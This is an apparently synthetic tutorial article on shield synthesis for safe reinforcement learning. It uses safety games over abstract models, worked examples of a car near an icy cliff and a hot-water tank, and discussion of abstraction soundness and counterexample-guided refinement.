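# Safety games over abstract models as a check on a reinforcement learning agent's actions

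## How a safety game decides whether an action is safe

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many episodes the agent settles on a policy (a rule for picking actions) that collects as much reward as it can. However, penalizing the agent for driving off a cliff doesn't prevent the first fall or guarantee that the trained agent won't fall again. A shield is a component in the loop between agent and environment that keeps the agent from taking any action that could lead to a violation of a safety rule, now or later. It works both during and after training.

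The shield must classify every action as safe or unsafe before the agent takes it. One way to do this is to treat the environment as an opponent in a game on a small finite model, and to solve the game before the agent starts.

### The model, the rule and the two players

The model is a transition system, which consists of a finite set of states $S$ and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a set $T(s,a)$ of possible next states. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to next states with given probabilities. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) turns an MDP into a game over a transition system by dropping the probabilities and keeping the possible transitions. In its example, a delivery drone flies over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. If the drone heads north from cell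 4A, it arrives in 4B with probability $p$; otherwise the wind carries it into 5B, where there is a building. The game omits $p$ and lets a second player, the environment, choose which of the two cells the drone enters.

The second player represents whatever the environment might do, such as a gust of wind. If the agent can stay safe when this player always picks the worst outcome, it can stay safe under every outcome, however unlikely. The drawback is that the game gives a freak gust the same weight as an ordinary one.

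The game also needs a safety specification, which is a rule whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The drone never hits a building" is an example. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives another, for traffic lights, that the green light may not switch between the highway and the farm road unless both roads have red in between. "The drone eventually delivers its package" is not a safety specification, because however long the drone has delayed, it could still deliver later. The traffic-light rule depends on what the lights showed a moment ago, which a finite machine called the safety automaton can record. Once this memory is part of the state, breaking the rule always means entering some set $U$ of unsafe states. The agent wins the safety game if play never enters $U$, and the environment wins otherwise.

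### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

A check that needs no game, and much less computation, is to look at $T(s,a)$ before each action and refuse the action if the set contains an unsafe state. This fails for anything with momentum. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when no monitor could detect anything abnormal.

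Let the car be $d$ cells from the cliff, with $d$ from 1 to 10, and let its speed $v$ be 0, 1, 2 or 3. That makes 40 states. At each step the agent holds the speed or changes it by 1, staying between 0 and 3. The car then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. If that speed is above 0, the car may slide one cell further because the road is icy. Reaching $d = 0$ or less is unsafe.

Suppose the car is at $d = 5$ with speed 2, and the agent accelerates. At speed 3 the car covers three cells, or four if it slips, and ends up at $d = 2$ or $d = 1$. Both are on solid ground, so the one-step check passes. But the car can brake only from speed 3 to speed 2, so from $d = 2$ it reaches the edge and goes over even if it doesn't slip. The one-step check rejects every action at $d = 2$, but by then it is too late to keep the car from going over.

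A check that looked two steps ahead would catch this case but miss others. The number of steps needed depends on the system, and solving the game is attractive because nobody has to guess that number in advance.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The procedure maintains a set $D$ of states from which the environment can force a violation. At the start $D$ is just $U$. Each round adds every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome already in $D$, and the rounds continue until one of them adds nothing:

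$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : T(s,a) \cap D_i \neq \emptyset \text{ for every action } a \,\}.$$

An action is unsafe if any of its possible outcomes is unsafe, because the agent can't control which outcome occurs. A state can still be safe when some of its actions are unsafe, as long as the agent can choose a safe one instead.

A state in $D$ that is not itself unsafe is a dangerous state. No violation has occurred there yet, but the environment can force one whatever the agent does. The states outside $D$ form the winning region $W$.

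Braking is always the car's safest action, so we only need to check what happens when the agent brakes. At speed 0 or 1, braking leaves the car stationary at once, and a stationary car does not slip, so these states never enter $D$. From speed 2, the car brakes to 1 and travels one or two cells. This can take it over the edge if $d$ is 1 or 2, so round 1 adds $(d,v) = (1,2)$ and $(2,2)$. From speed 3, it brakes to 2 and travels two or three cells, so round 1 also adds $(1,3)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,3)$.

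Round 2 looks for states that lead into those five. From $(4,3)$ braking leads to $(2,2)$ or $(1,2)$, which are both in $D$ by now. From $(5,3)$ it leads to $(3,2)$, which is fine, or after a slip to $(2,2)$, which isn't, and one bad outcome is enough. So round 2 adds $(4,3)$ and $(5,3)$. In round 3 the next candidate is $(6,3)$, but there braking leads to $(4,2)$ or $(3,2)$, and neither is in $D$. The round adds nothing and the computation stops, with 7 dangerous states and 33 winning ones out of 40. Each number in the grid is the round in which a state entered $D$, and a dot marks a winning state:

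| Speed | d=1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | · | · | · | · | · |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 0 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

From a state that entered $D$ in round $i$, every action has an outcome that entered in an earlier round, so the environment can bring about a violation within $i$ steps. Every state outside $D$ has some action whose outcomes all lie outside $D$, since otherwise one more round would have added that state. The agent can stay outside $D$ forever by always taking such an action.

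### The same answer as a greatest fixed point

One can also compute the winning region directly, by removal. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of lecture slides, start with all the states that are not unsafe and in each round delete those in which no action is certain to stay inside the remaining set:

$$W_0 = S \setminus U, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : T(s,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

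$W_i$ is the complement of $D_i$ in every round, so both computations stop in the same round. The result is a fixed point, which means another round of deletion would change nothing.

$W$ is usually not the only fixed point. A round of deletion also leaves the empty set unchanged, as well as the set of the ten car states with speed 0, since a parked car can stay parked. A shield built on the second set would be perfectly safe but would never let the car move. $W$ is the greatest fixed point, the one that contains all the others, because if every state in a set has an action that is certain to stay in the set, no round of deletion removes any of those states.

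The algorithm terminates because there are finitely many states, deleted states never return, and every round except the last deletes at least one. A program that rescans the whole graph in every round may need as many rounds as there are states, which makes the running time roughly quadratic. To avoid that, the program can store for each state the number of its actions that still have no outcome in $D$. When a state enters $D$, the program follows the arrows into that state backwards, strikes out the actions they belong to and lowers the counts. Any state whose count reaches zero enters $D$ next. The program handles each arrow once, which gives the linear bound in the literature. Bloem and colleagues quote $O(x+y)$ for a game with $x$ states and $y$ edges. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) has $O(m)$ for $m$ edges and calls $D$ the attractor of $U$, its usual name in game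 theory.

Solving the game in time linear in the size of the graph is as good as one could hope for, but the graph can be enormous. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) gives the example of a factory cell with ten machines of five states each, which already has about ten million joint states.

### Reading off the allowed actions

Given $W$, one more pass over the graph produces the rule that the shield applies at run time. In each winning state $s$ it allows the actions

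$$\{\, a : T(s,a) \subseteq W \,\},$$

that is, every action whose possible outcomes are all winning. This rule is the most permissive strategy. For the car it comes down to a minimum distance for each new speed, whatever the speed was before:

| New speed | Farthest the car can travel | One-step check allows it from | Game allows it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cells | d = 1 | d = 1 |
| 1 | 2 cells | d = 3 | d = 3 |
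| 2 | 3 cells | d = 4 | d = 6 |
| 3 | 4 cells | d = 5 | d = 10 |

Accelerating from speed 2 passes the one-step check when $d \ge 5$, but it is safe only when $d \ge 10$. A two-step check would require $d \ge 8$, which is still not enough.

Suppose the car is at $d = 9$. It accelerates to 3, slips, and lands at $d = 5$. It brakes to 2, slips, and lands at $d = 2$. It brakes to 1, slips again, and goes over the edge. This happens only if the car slips three times in a row. If it had a one in ten chance of slipping at each step, independently, the chance of three slips would be one in a thousand, but the game would still rule out accelerating. Anyone who finds this too strict can put probabilities back into the model and set a risk threshold, but then loses the absolute guarantee.

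In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz compare strategies by the set of plays each one allows. The most permissive winning strategy allows every play that any other winning strategy allows. In a safety game, this strategy exists and consists of staying in $W$. Once play leaves $W$, the environment can force a loss, so no winning strategy lets play leave. The strategy needs no memory, so a shield can be a lookup table from states to lists of actions.

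They also show that a largest winning strategy exists only in games that are effectively safety games. For example, the drone that must eventually deliver its package can circle once more first, or a hundred times more, and each of these strategies wins. But a strategy that allowed all of them would also allow the drone to circle forever, which loses. So a designer who wants to give the agent as much freedom as the rule permits has a good reason to stick to safety specifications, in addition to avoiding the extra computation that harder games require.

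Whether an action counts as safe depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action their shield removes, there is some MDP, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which taking the action brings a non-zero probability of violation no matter what the learner does afterwards. A shield built only from the model therefore cannot allow more actions and keep its guarantee, though one built with better knowledge of the environment might well be able to.

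### Which player moves first

In the car game, the agent chooses a speed, and then the car either slips on the ice or grips. Suppose instead that a sensor reported the grip for the coming step before the agent chose. The winning region would stay the same, because the sensor might report a slip every time, and braking is already the best response to a slip. The allowed actions would change a little, though. If the sensor reported firm grip, the agent could safely accelerate from speed 2 to 3 at $d = 9$, since the car would land at $(6,3)$, which is in the winning region.

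In other games, the order of moves also changes the winning region. If the agent moves first, a winning state needs one action that works against every reply. If the environment moves first, the condition is easier to satisfy because the agent can choose a different action for each move. In a toy example from Bloem and colleagues, a system reads an input bit and writes an output bit. From the initial state, a mismatch between the bits leads to a second state, where the input alone determines whether something unsafe follows. A system that sees the input first can stay safe forever by copying it. If it had to write its bit before seeing the input, the environment could always supply the opposite bit, so the initial state would be losing too.

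The order of moves in the game has to match the order in reality. If the game lets the environment move first but the real agent has to act before seeing the environment's move, the winning region may be too large, and then the safety guarantee is false. The opposite mistake preserves the guarantee but may rule out actions that are safe.

Papers differ on who moves first in the game, so a formula copied from one paper may be wrong in another. Könighofer and colleagues let the agent move first, while Alshiekh and colleagues let the environment move first. In the latter game, the environment's move is the observation of the current state, which the agent has before it acts, so moving second gives the agent no information it would lack in practice. Alechina and Logan solve the game with the agent moving first, but then use the rule of Alshiekh and colleagues, in which the shield reads the observation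 before it lists the allowed actions. This combination is safe because an action that works for all observations works for the actual one, but it can block actions that would be safe for the actual observation.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can apply the list of allowed actions at two points in the learning loop. In pre-shielding, or preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent only the safe actions to choose from. In post-shielding, or post-posed shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe. With the car at $d = 9$ and speed 2, a pre-shield offers "brake" and "hold". A post-shield allows either of these and replaces "accelerate" with one of them. Both methods use the same winning region and give the same guarantee.

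Pre-shielding leaves the final choice of action to the agent, but it requires a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms, including deep Q-learning, have versions that can do this, and that integration can be hard without one. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training and follows a fixed policy.

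In post-shielding, the shield replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses them, which makes it unclear how to assign rewards. If the agent chooses "accelerate" and the shield makes the car hold its speed instead, the reward could be assigned to either action. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. The agent can record a punishment for the rejected action, or it can credit that action with the reward that the replacement earned. Crediting the rejected action gives the agent no reason to stop choosing it. Punishment discourages the choice but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one, so that the replacement reflects the agent's ranking.

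If the shield doesn't change over time, the environment and shield together form another MDP under either arrangement, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs still converges.

In a small experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, an agent steers a drone to a delivery point in a grid world, and the game treats a second drone as an opponent that tries to collide with it. They trained the agent with and without a pre-shield and averaged the results over five runs. The unshielded agent, which was penalized for each violation, eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward to the shielded one. The shielded agent had no violations and learned in a fraction of the time, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone. The absence of violations is unsurprising, since the game and the experiment used the same grid. The faster learning is more interesting,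 but it need not carry over to other tasks. The researchers also warn that a restrictive shield can slow learning by keeping the agent from exploring.

### From factory supervisors to learning agents

Control engineers had the core of the method in the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that move by discrete events, such as machines that start, finish and break down. Their theory divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. Much like a pre-shield, the supervisor only disables events and never forces them. Disabling everything would often satisfy the specification but be useless, so they looked for the supervisor that disables as little as possible. They reduced this problem to finding the largest controllable set of event sequences inside the set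 of legal ones. Their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* says that the basic computations are polynomial in the number of states, but that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of component processes.

Bloem and colleagues introduced the term "shield" in 2015 for hardware. A chip design may be too complex to verify, but a small circuit attached to it can read its inputs and outputs and correct the outputs when a few critical properties are at risk. The circuit must do this without delay and without knowing future inputs. It must also act when the design is about to leave the winning region, because by the time an unsafe state is next, it may be too late to correct the output. For the traffic-light controller, their tool produced such a shield in a fraction of a second. The construction needs no knowledge of the design, so it also suits a neural network that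 is still learning. Alshiekh and colleagues, some of them from the same group, applied it to reinforcement learning in a 2017 preprint. The hardware shield makes no assumptions about its inputs, but if a car's position could change arbitrarily from one moment to the next, no speed would be safe near a cliff. They therefore added to the game a coarse finite model of how the environment can evolve, so the guarantee depends on how well that model describes the environment.

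## When a verdict on the abstraction holds in the environment

The car game has 40 states, so a program can solve it immediately. A real car's distance and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states and no program can list them. Designers therefore solve the game on an abstraction, a smaller transition system whose states each stand for many states of the environment. They then use the result to decide what the agent may do in the environment. This step needs justification, because a win in the abstraction may not be a win in the environment.

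### Transitions between blocks

Divide the state space into finitely many blocks, so that every state $s$ lies in exactly one of them, and write $[s]$ for that block. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, use the boxes of a rectangular grid. In their construction, block $C$ leads to block $C'$ under action $a$ if at least one state in $C$ can reach at least one state in $C'$:

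$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \iff T(s,a) \cap C' \neq \emptyset \text{ for some } s \in C.$$

A block counts as safe only if all of its states are safe. The computation then proceeds as it did for the car, with blocks in place of states, and produces a set of winning blocks and a list of allowed actions for each. At run time, the shield looks up the block that contains the current state and allows the actions listed for that block.

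This rule is pessimistic. If a block contains a thousand states and an action is dangerous in one of them, the shield disallows the action in all of them.

### Why a win on the blocks is a win on the states

Suppose a run starts in a winning block and the agent only takes actions that the shield allows. Then the run never reaches an unsafe state. The proof follows a single step of the run and then repeats:

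1. The real state $s$ lies in a winning block $C$. Every winning block has at least one allowed action, so the agent can take one. Call it $a$.
2. The environment moves to some state $s'$ in $T(s,a)$. The blocks cover the whole state space, so $s'$ lies in some block $C'$.
3. Since $s$ is in $C$ and $s'$ is in $C'$, the definition above gives $C \xrightarrow{a} C'$.
4. The shield allows $a$ in $C$ only if every block that $C$ leads to under $a$ is winning. So $C'$ is winning.
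5. A winning block contains no unsafe state, so $s'$ is safe. And because $C'$ is winning, step 1 applies again with $s'$ in place of $s$.

The proof does not depend on the size or shape of the blocks. Only step 3 requires the abstraction to agree with the environment, and that step fails if the abstraction omits a real transition.

In the 40-state car example, one missing transition is enough to make the shield unsafe. If the model omits the slip that carries a braking car from $(5,3)$ to $(2,2)$, braking from $(5,3)$ leads only to $(3,2)$, so $(5,3)$ becomes a winning state. The shield then lets the car accelerate from speed 2 to 3 at $d = 9$, which the correct shield forbids. The real car can accelerate there, slip to $(5,3)$, brake, and slip to $(2,2)$. The shield allows no action in $(2,2)$, which is a dangerous state even in the incomplete model, and one more slip sends the car over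 the edge.

Step 3 requires every real transition to appear in the model. An abstraction that meets this requirement is called sound. The proof still holds if the model also contains transitions that can't happen in the environment, so a designer who is unsure whether a transition is possible can include it and keep the guarantee.

### What merging costs the car

The converse of the result is false, because the agent may lose the game on the blocks even when it can stay safe in the environment. This happens in the car example if we keep the four speeds separate but merge neighbouring distances.

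Merging distances in pairs gives the blocks {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} and {9,10} at each speed, so there are 20 blocks in place of 40 states. At speed 2, only {1,2} is dangerous, which matches the full game. At speed 3, the car brakes to speed 2 and travels two or three cells. From {5,6} it can end up at distance 4, 3 or 2. Distance 2 lies in {1,2}, so {5,6} is dangerous. But the car can reach distance 2 only from $d = 5$. A car at $(6,3)$ ends up at $d = 4$ or 3 and is safe, but it counts as dangerous because it shares a block with $(5,3)$.

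This misclassified state affects decisions further back. In the full game, the car may accelerate to speed 3 only at $d = 10$, from where it lands at 7 or 6. The shield forbids this move because it counts $(6,3)$ as dangerous. It would have to forbid the move even if it classified $(6,3)$ correctly, because $d = 10$ is in the same block as $d = 9$, where accelerating is unsafe. So a car at speed 2 may not accelerate anywhere on the track.

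Merging in fives leaves 8 blocks, a near one (1 to 5) and a far one (6 to 10) at each speed. Suppose the car is at $d = 10$ with speed 1 and the agent tries to accelerate to 2. The car would land at $d = 8$ or 7, but a car at $d = 6$, in the same block, would land at 4 or 3, so the game includes the near block among the possible outcomes. A car in the near block at speed 2 might be at $d = 1$, where no action can save it. In effect, the game lets the car move from $d = 10$ to $d = 1$ in one step. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration, and a car that starts at speed 0 or 1 can never go faster than 1.

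| Distances merged | Blocks | States in winning blocks | Speed 1 allowed from | Speed 2 allowed from | Speed 3 allowed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 40 | 33 | d = 3 | d = 6 | d = 10 |
| in pairs | 20 | 32 | d = 3 | d = 7 | never |
| in fives | 8 | 25 | d = 6 | never | never |
| all ten | 4 | 20 | never | never | never |

Every transition in these merged games is possible for some car in the block, but a sequence of them may be impossible for any single car, because the environment can enter a block in one state and leave it from another. A long enough chain of these switches can make even safe states look dangerous. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, a point circles an obstacle forever without touching it, yet no cell of the grid is classified as safe.

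All four shields in the table keep the car on solid ground. The last one does so by never letting it move.

### Extra transitions and missing transitions

An abstraction can be wrong by including extra transitions or by missing real ones. An extra transition gives the environment another reply, so the winning region can only shrink, and the shield may block actions that are in fact safe. A missing transition takes a reply away from the environment, so the winning region can only grow. It may then include states from which the environment can force a safety violation, and the shield may allow actions that lead to them.

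The errors don't cancel out. A coarse model that omits a slip can be too strict at one distance and unsafe at another. A designer can spot excessive caution before the agent takes a step, because the starting state is outside the winning region or the lists of allowed actions are short. A missing transition doesn't show up in the game's solution, so someone has to find it by testing. This happened when Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, built a shield from too few simulated samples and then found an unsafe run.

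A missing transition does no damage if it leads to a winning block, because the shield allows the same actions with or without it. But no one can confirm this for a transition they haven't noticed.

### Which relation a shield needs

Computer scientists worked out the conditions for carrying a strategy from one system to another before anyone applied shields to learning agents. The older notion of simulation asks whether one system can match every step of another, and doesn't distinguish who chose the step. A component could therefore pass the test by refusing inputs from its environment. In 1998, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, introduced a version that separates the players' choices. Applied to an abstraction and a real system, it is a game between a challenger and a defender, and each round has four steps:

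1. The challenger picks a move for the agent in the abstraction.
2. The defender answers with a move for the agent in the real system.
3. The challenger picks one of the outcomes that this move can have in the real system.
4. The defender has to find a matching outcome in the abstraction.

If the defender can keep matching moves forever, then for every strategy the agent has in the abstraction, it has a strategy in the real system whose runs all match runs of the abstract strategy. This requires the real system to give the agent at least as much choice as the abstraction does, and the environment at most as much. If both systems are finite, a program can check in polynomial time whether the defender can do this.

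However, this relation is too weak for a shield that is a lookup table from blocks to actions. In step 2, the defender knows the exact real state and may choose a different action from the challenger's. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, give a small example in which two real states share a block but need different actions to make the step that the abstraction guarantees, so a controller that knows only the block gets one of them wrong. In a second example, one real state corresponds to two abstract states that call for different actions. The controller for the real system must then remember earlier states to know which abstract state applies, although the controller for the abstraction needs no memory. In practice, this can mean running the whole abstraction alongside the controller, and some abstractions have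 millions of states and billions of transitions.

Their feedback refinement relation closes the first gap by requiring the same action on both sides. It closes the second by requiring the abstraction to list every abstract state that corresponds to a real successor, where alternating refinement needs only one of them. With blocks that don't overlap, each successor has just one, and the relation takes a simple form. Let $T^{\#}(C,a)$ be the set of blocks that the abstraction lists as possible after action $a$ in block $C$. For every state $s$, each action available in $[s]$ has to be available in $s$, and for each such action

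$$\{\, [s'] : s' \in T(s,a) \,\} \subseteq T^{\#}([s],a).$$

*Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives the definition in essentially this form and notes that it is a special case of alternating simulation. Step 3 of the soundness proof used the displayed condition. Reissig and colleagues prove that the relation is both necessary and sufficient for all controllers designed on the abstraction to carry over to the environment, whatever their specifications. If the abstraction omits even one block containing a real successor, some controller will produce a real run that the abstraction rules out. That run may be harmless, but the abstraction cannot guarantee that it isn't a violation.

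An abstraction can also meet the condition when the exact successors of a block cannot be computed. It is enough to compute a region that is certain to contain them all and count every block the region touches as a possible successor. Any excess in the region adds transitions, which can rule out safe actions but do not weaken the guarantee.

### How a failed game shows where to cut

When the agent loses the game on the blocks, the designer needs to know whether it would also lose in the environment or the blocks are just too coarse. Using smaller blocks everywhere never shrinks the winning region if each new block lies inside an old one, but halving the side length of a grid in $n$ dimensions multiplies the number of blocks by $2^n$. Splitting only the blocks that could change the verdict would take less computation.

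*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, presents a method for verification, where no agent makes choices. The method starts with a coarse model and looks for a counterexample, a run that breaks the specification. If the real system can't produce that run, the counterexample is spurious and shows where the model needs more detail. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) extended the method to games. In a game, the counterexample has to be a whole strategy for the environment, with a reply to everything the agent might do, because the agent might have avoided any single bad run by acting differently. For a safety game, one can draw this strategy as a finite tree. Dahrendorf's *Summary* (2008) of the paper explains how to test the tree from the leaves upwards.

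For example, suppose the car with distances merged in fives may start anywhere from $d = 6$ to $d = 10$ at speed 3. It can brake safely from all five positions, but the environment wins the game on 8 blocks. When the agent brakes, the environment's strategy puts the car in the near block at speed 2, and from there the car goes over the edge whatever the agent does next.

The test works backward from that last step. In the near block at speed 2, the environment can push the car over, whatever the agent does, only from $d = 1$ and $d = 2$, because at $d = 3$ the car can brake to speed 1 and travel at most two cells. Braking does not bring the car to $d = 1$ or 2 from any starting position, since even from $d = 6$ the car gets no closer than $d = 3$. The counterexample is therefore spurious. If braking did bring the car there from some starting position, the environment could really win from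 that position, and no refinement would help.

The test also shows where to cut the near block at speed 2. The environment's strategy works for two of its five positions and fails for the other three, so the block should become {1,2} and {3,4,5}. This single cut gives 9 blocks, and solving the game again gives the exact winning region, with 33 winning states and 7 dangerous ones. The uniform grid of pairs has 20 blocks and still misclassifies $(6,3)$. The procedure as Dahrendorf describes it cuts every block in the tree where the test separates the states, so it would produce more than nine blocks.

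*Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) addresses the same problem for games that also contain chance moves. The aim is again an abstraction coarse enough to solve but not so coarse that it removes every winning strategy.

Another approach solves the game on the blocks twice to separate real losses from uncertain ones. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) distinguishes may-transitions, which some state in a block can make, from must-transitions, which every state in the block can make. If the agent wins even when the environment has all its may-transitions, the agent really wins. If the environment wins using only must-transitions, the agent really loses. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", and only blocks with this verdict can be worth cutting. For the car with distances merged in pairs, 16 blocks are won,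 3 are lost, and only {5,6} at speed 3, the one block that mixes winning and dangerous states, is unknown. With distances merged in fives, 5 blocks are won, 3 are unknown and none is certainly lost.

A must-transition may lead from one block to a set of blocks, which means that every state in the first block can reach at least one block in the set. If every must-transition had to lead to a single block, the abstraction would leave out facts that hold for all the states in a block but come true in different blocks for different states.

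### What automatic refinement does not supply

Refinement stops once the agent wins from the starting states, but the shield may still be much stricter than necessary. With the nine blocks above, the winning region is exact, but the shield never allows speed 3 or lets a car parked at $d = 3$, 4 or 5 creep forward. In the extreme case, two blocks are enough to prove that the agent can stay safe, one for the 33 winning states and one for the 7 dangerous ones, because braking in a winning state always leads to a winning state. But braking is the only action that is safe in all 33 states, so a shield built on these two blocks would allow nothing else.

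De Alfaro and colleagues prove that a finite abstraction of roughly this kind exists for every safety property that holds in a game, even when the game has infinitely many states. The proof groups states in which the property and its parts have the same truth values. In a safety game, one of those values is whether the agent can win from the state, so building the abstraction this way requires having already solved the game. Their framework also lets the agent choose differently in different states of the same block, which a lookup table can't do.

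Dahrendorf notes that the refinement loop used to search for an abstraction is guaranteed to terminate for finite games, and for infinite games in which certain equivalences sort the states into finitely many classes. In other infinite games, it may keep refining the abstraction forever.

A cut is also useless if the sensors can't distinguish its two sides. If the distance sensor can confuse $d = 2$ with $d = 3$, the shield cannot apply different lists to {1,2} and {3,4,5}. To handle this, Reissig and colleagues relate each real state to every block that the sensor might report for it, and require the controller to work for all of those blocks.

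The most serious gap is that the procedure assumes its description of the environment is correct. To test a counterexample, it has to compute which real states can reach a given set under a given action, and it can do this from equations or a program that describes the environment. If that description leaves out the ice, so does every test, and each cut brings the shield closer to the exact solution for a dry road. That solution allows accelerating to speed 3 from $d = 7$. On ice, a single slip at that moment puts the car at $(3,3)$, and it goes over the edge two steps later even if it brakes all the way without slipping again.

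## A water tank with an abstraction written by hand

The simplest way to get a description of the environment is to have someone who knows it write one. Alshiekh and colleagues do this for a hot-water tank, their paper's running example. The tank holds 100 litres. Once a second, the agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and nothing while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second in either case.

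A heater keeps the water warm. Its energy use depends on the water level, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn at which levels the heater uses little energy. While the agent learns, the tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also hold each new setting for at least three seconds.

The shield has to enforce the rules about the level and the valve. Neither rule involves energy, so the heater, however complicated, can be left out of the model.

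### The rule as a formula and as an automaton

The researchers write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about runs. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step", so $XX$ refers to the step after next. The specification is

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\wedge\; & G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \to (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big) \\
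\wedge\; & G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \to (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line keeps the tank from running dry or overflowing. Under the second line, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that, three in all. The last line is the same rule with open and closed swapped.

Standard algorithms translate a safety formula of this kind into a safety automaton. Here the automaton only has to remember how long the valve has held its current setting, and once that reaches three seconds the exact number no longer matters. Six states are enough, plus an error state:

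| State | Valve so far | Settings allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| $q_a$ | closed for 3 seconds or more | close (stay in $q_a$) or open (go to $q_b$) |
| $q_b$ | open for 1 second | open (go to $q_c$) |
| $q_c$ | open for 2 seconds | open (go to $q_d$) |
| $q_d$ | open for 3 seconds or more | open (stay in $q_d$) or close (go to $q_e$) |
| $q_e$ | closed for 1 second | close (go to $q_f$) |
| $q_f$ | closed for 2 seconds | close (go to $q_a$) |

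Any other setting leads to the error state, and so does a level below 1 or above 99 litres. The automaton is thus one litre stricter at each end than the formula, which only requires a level between 0 and 100. The limits below follow from the automaton's stricter range.

### A model made from four numbers

The abstraction is also an automaton, but it checks the environment instead of the agent. It reads valve settings and water levels, and enters its own error state when the tank does something the abstraction rules out. The abstraction is sound if no run of the real tank reaches that state. This restates the condition from the previous section, since a transition missing from the abstraction is a real event the automaton would reject.

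The automaton has 100 ordinary states, one for each litre of water level. State 0 stands for levels from 0 up to 1, and state 99 for levels from 99 up to 100. The transitions follow from the four flow limits. With the valve open, the level rises by between $1 - 1 = 0$ and $2 - 0 = 2$ litres in a second, so the automaton can stay in its state or move up by one or two. With the valve closed, the level falls by at most 1 litre in a second, so the automaton can stay or move down by one.

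One-litre cells suit this tank because the flow limits are whole litres per second. Half-litre cells would double the number of levels without changing any of the shield's decisions, while two-litre cells would halve it but make the shield noticeably stricter, as the next calculation shows.

### The product game and its two limits

Whether an action is safe depends on both the water level and the valve's recent history, so the game runs the two automata together. Each pair of states, one from each automaton, is a state of the game, which gives $6 \times 100 = 600$ states. The game also has one error state, reached when any rule is broken, and one state that the paper calls a paradise state, reached on any departure from the model, for a total of 602.

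The backward computation from the first section finds the dangerous states. In 12 of the 600 pairs, the level is already in the bottom or top litre, which the rule forbids. If the level is between 1 and 2 litres and the valve has been closed for two seconds, the valve must stay closed for another second, and the level may fall below 1 litre. So this pair is dangerous, and so is the pair one second earlier, when the level is between 2 and 3 litres and the valve has been closed for one second. Alshiekh and colleagues trace this chain back to a tank with between 3 and 4 litres and a valve that has been open for at least three seconds. That pair is not dangerous, because the agent can leave the valve open, but closing it is unsafe.

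The computation stops after two rounds with nine dangerous pairs, three at low levels and six at high ones. In all nine, the valve has just changed and the agent can't change it back yet. That leaves 579 winning pairs.

Simple arithmetic also gives both limits. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, during which the level can rise by up to 2 litres a second. Since $93 + 3 \times 2 = 99$, the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the level can fall by up to 1 litre a second. Since $4 - 3 \times 1 = 1$, the shield blocks closing below 4 litres.

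| Valve has been | Agent wants to | One-step check allows it | Game allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed for 3 s or more | open it | up to 97 litres | up to 93 litres |
| open for 3 s or more | close it | from 2 litres | from 4 litres |
| closed for 3 s or more | keep it closed | from 2 litres | from 2 litres |
| open for 3 s or more | keep it open | up to 97 litres | up to 97 litres |

The one-step check goes wrong only when the valve changes, because only a change commits the agent for longer than a second. Without the rule about wear, the one-step check would be enough for this tank, and there would be no need for a game.

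With two-litre cells the game would have 302 states, and the shield would block opening at 92 litres or more and closing below 8. The limit for closing doubles because a fall of one litre can take the water into the next cell down, and in the game it may then already be at the bottom of that cell. In three seconds the level in the game can therefore fall by three cells, or 6 litres instead of 3.

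### Paradise states

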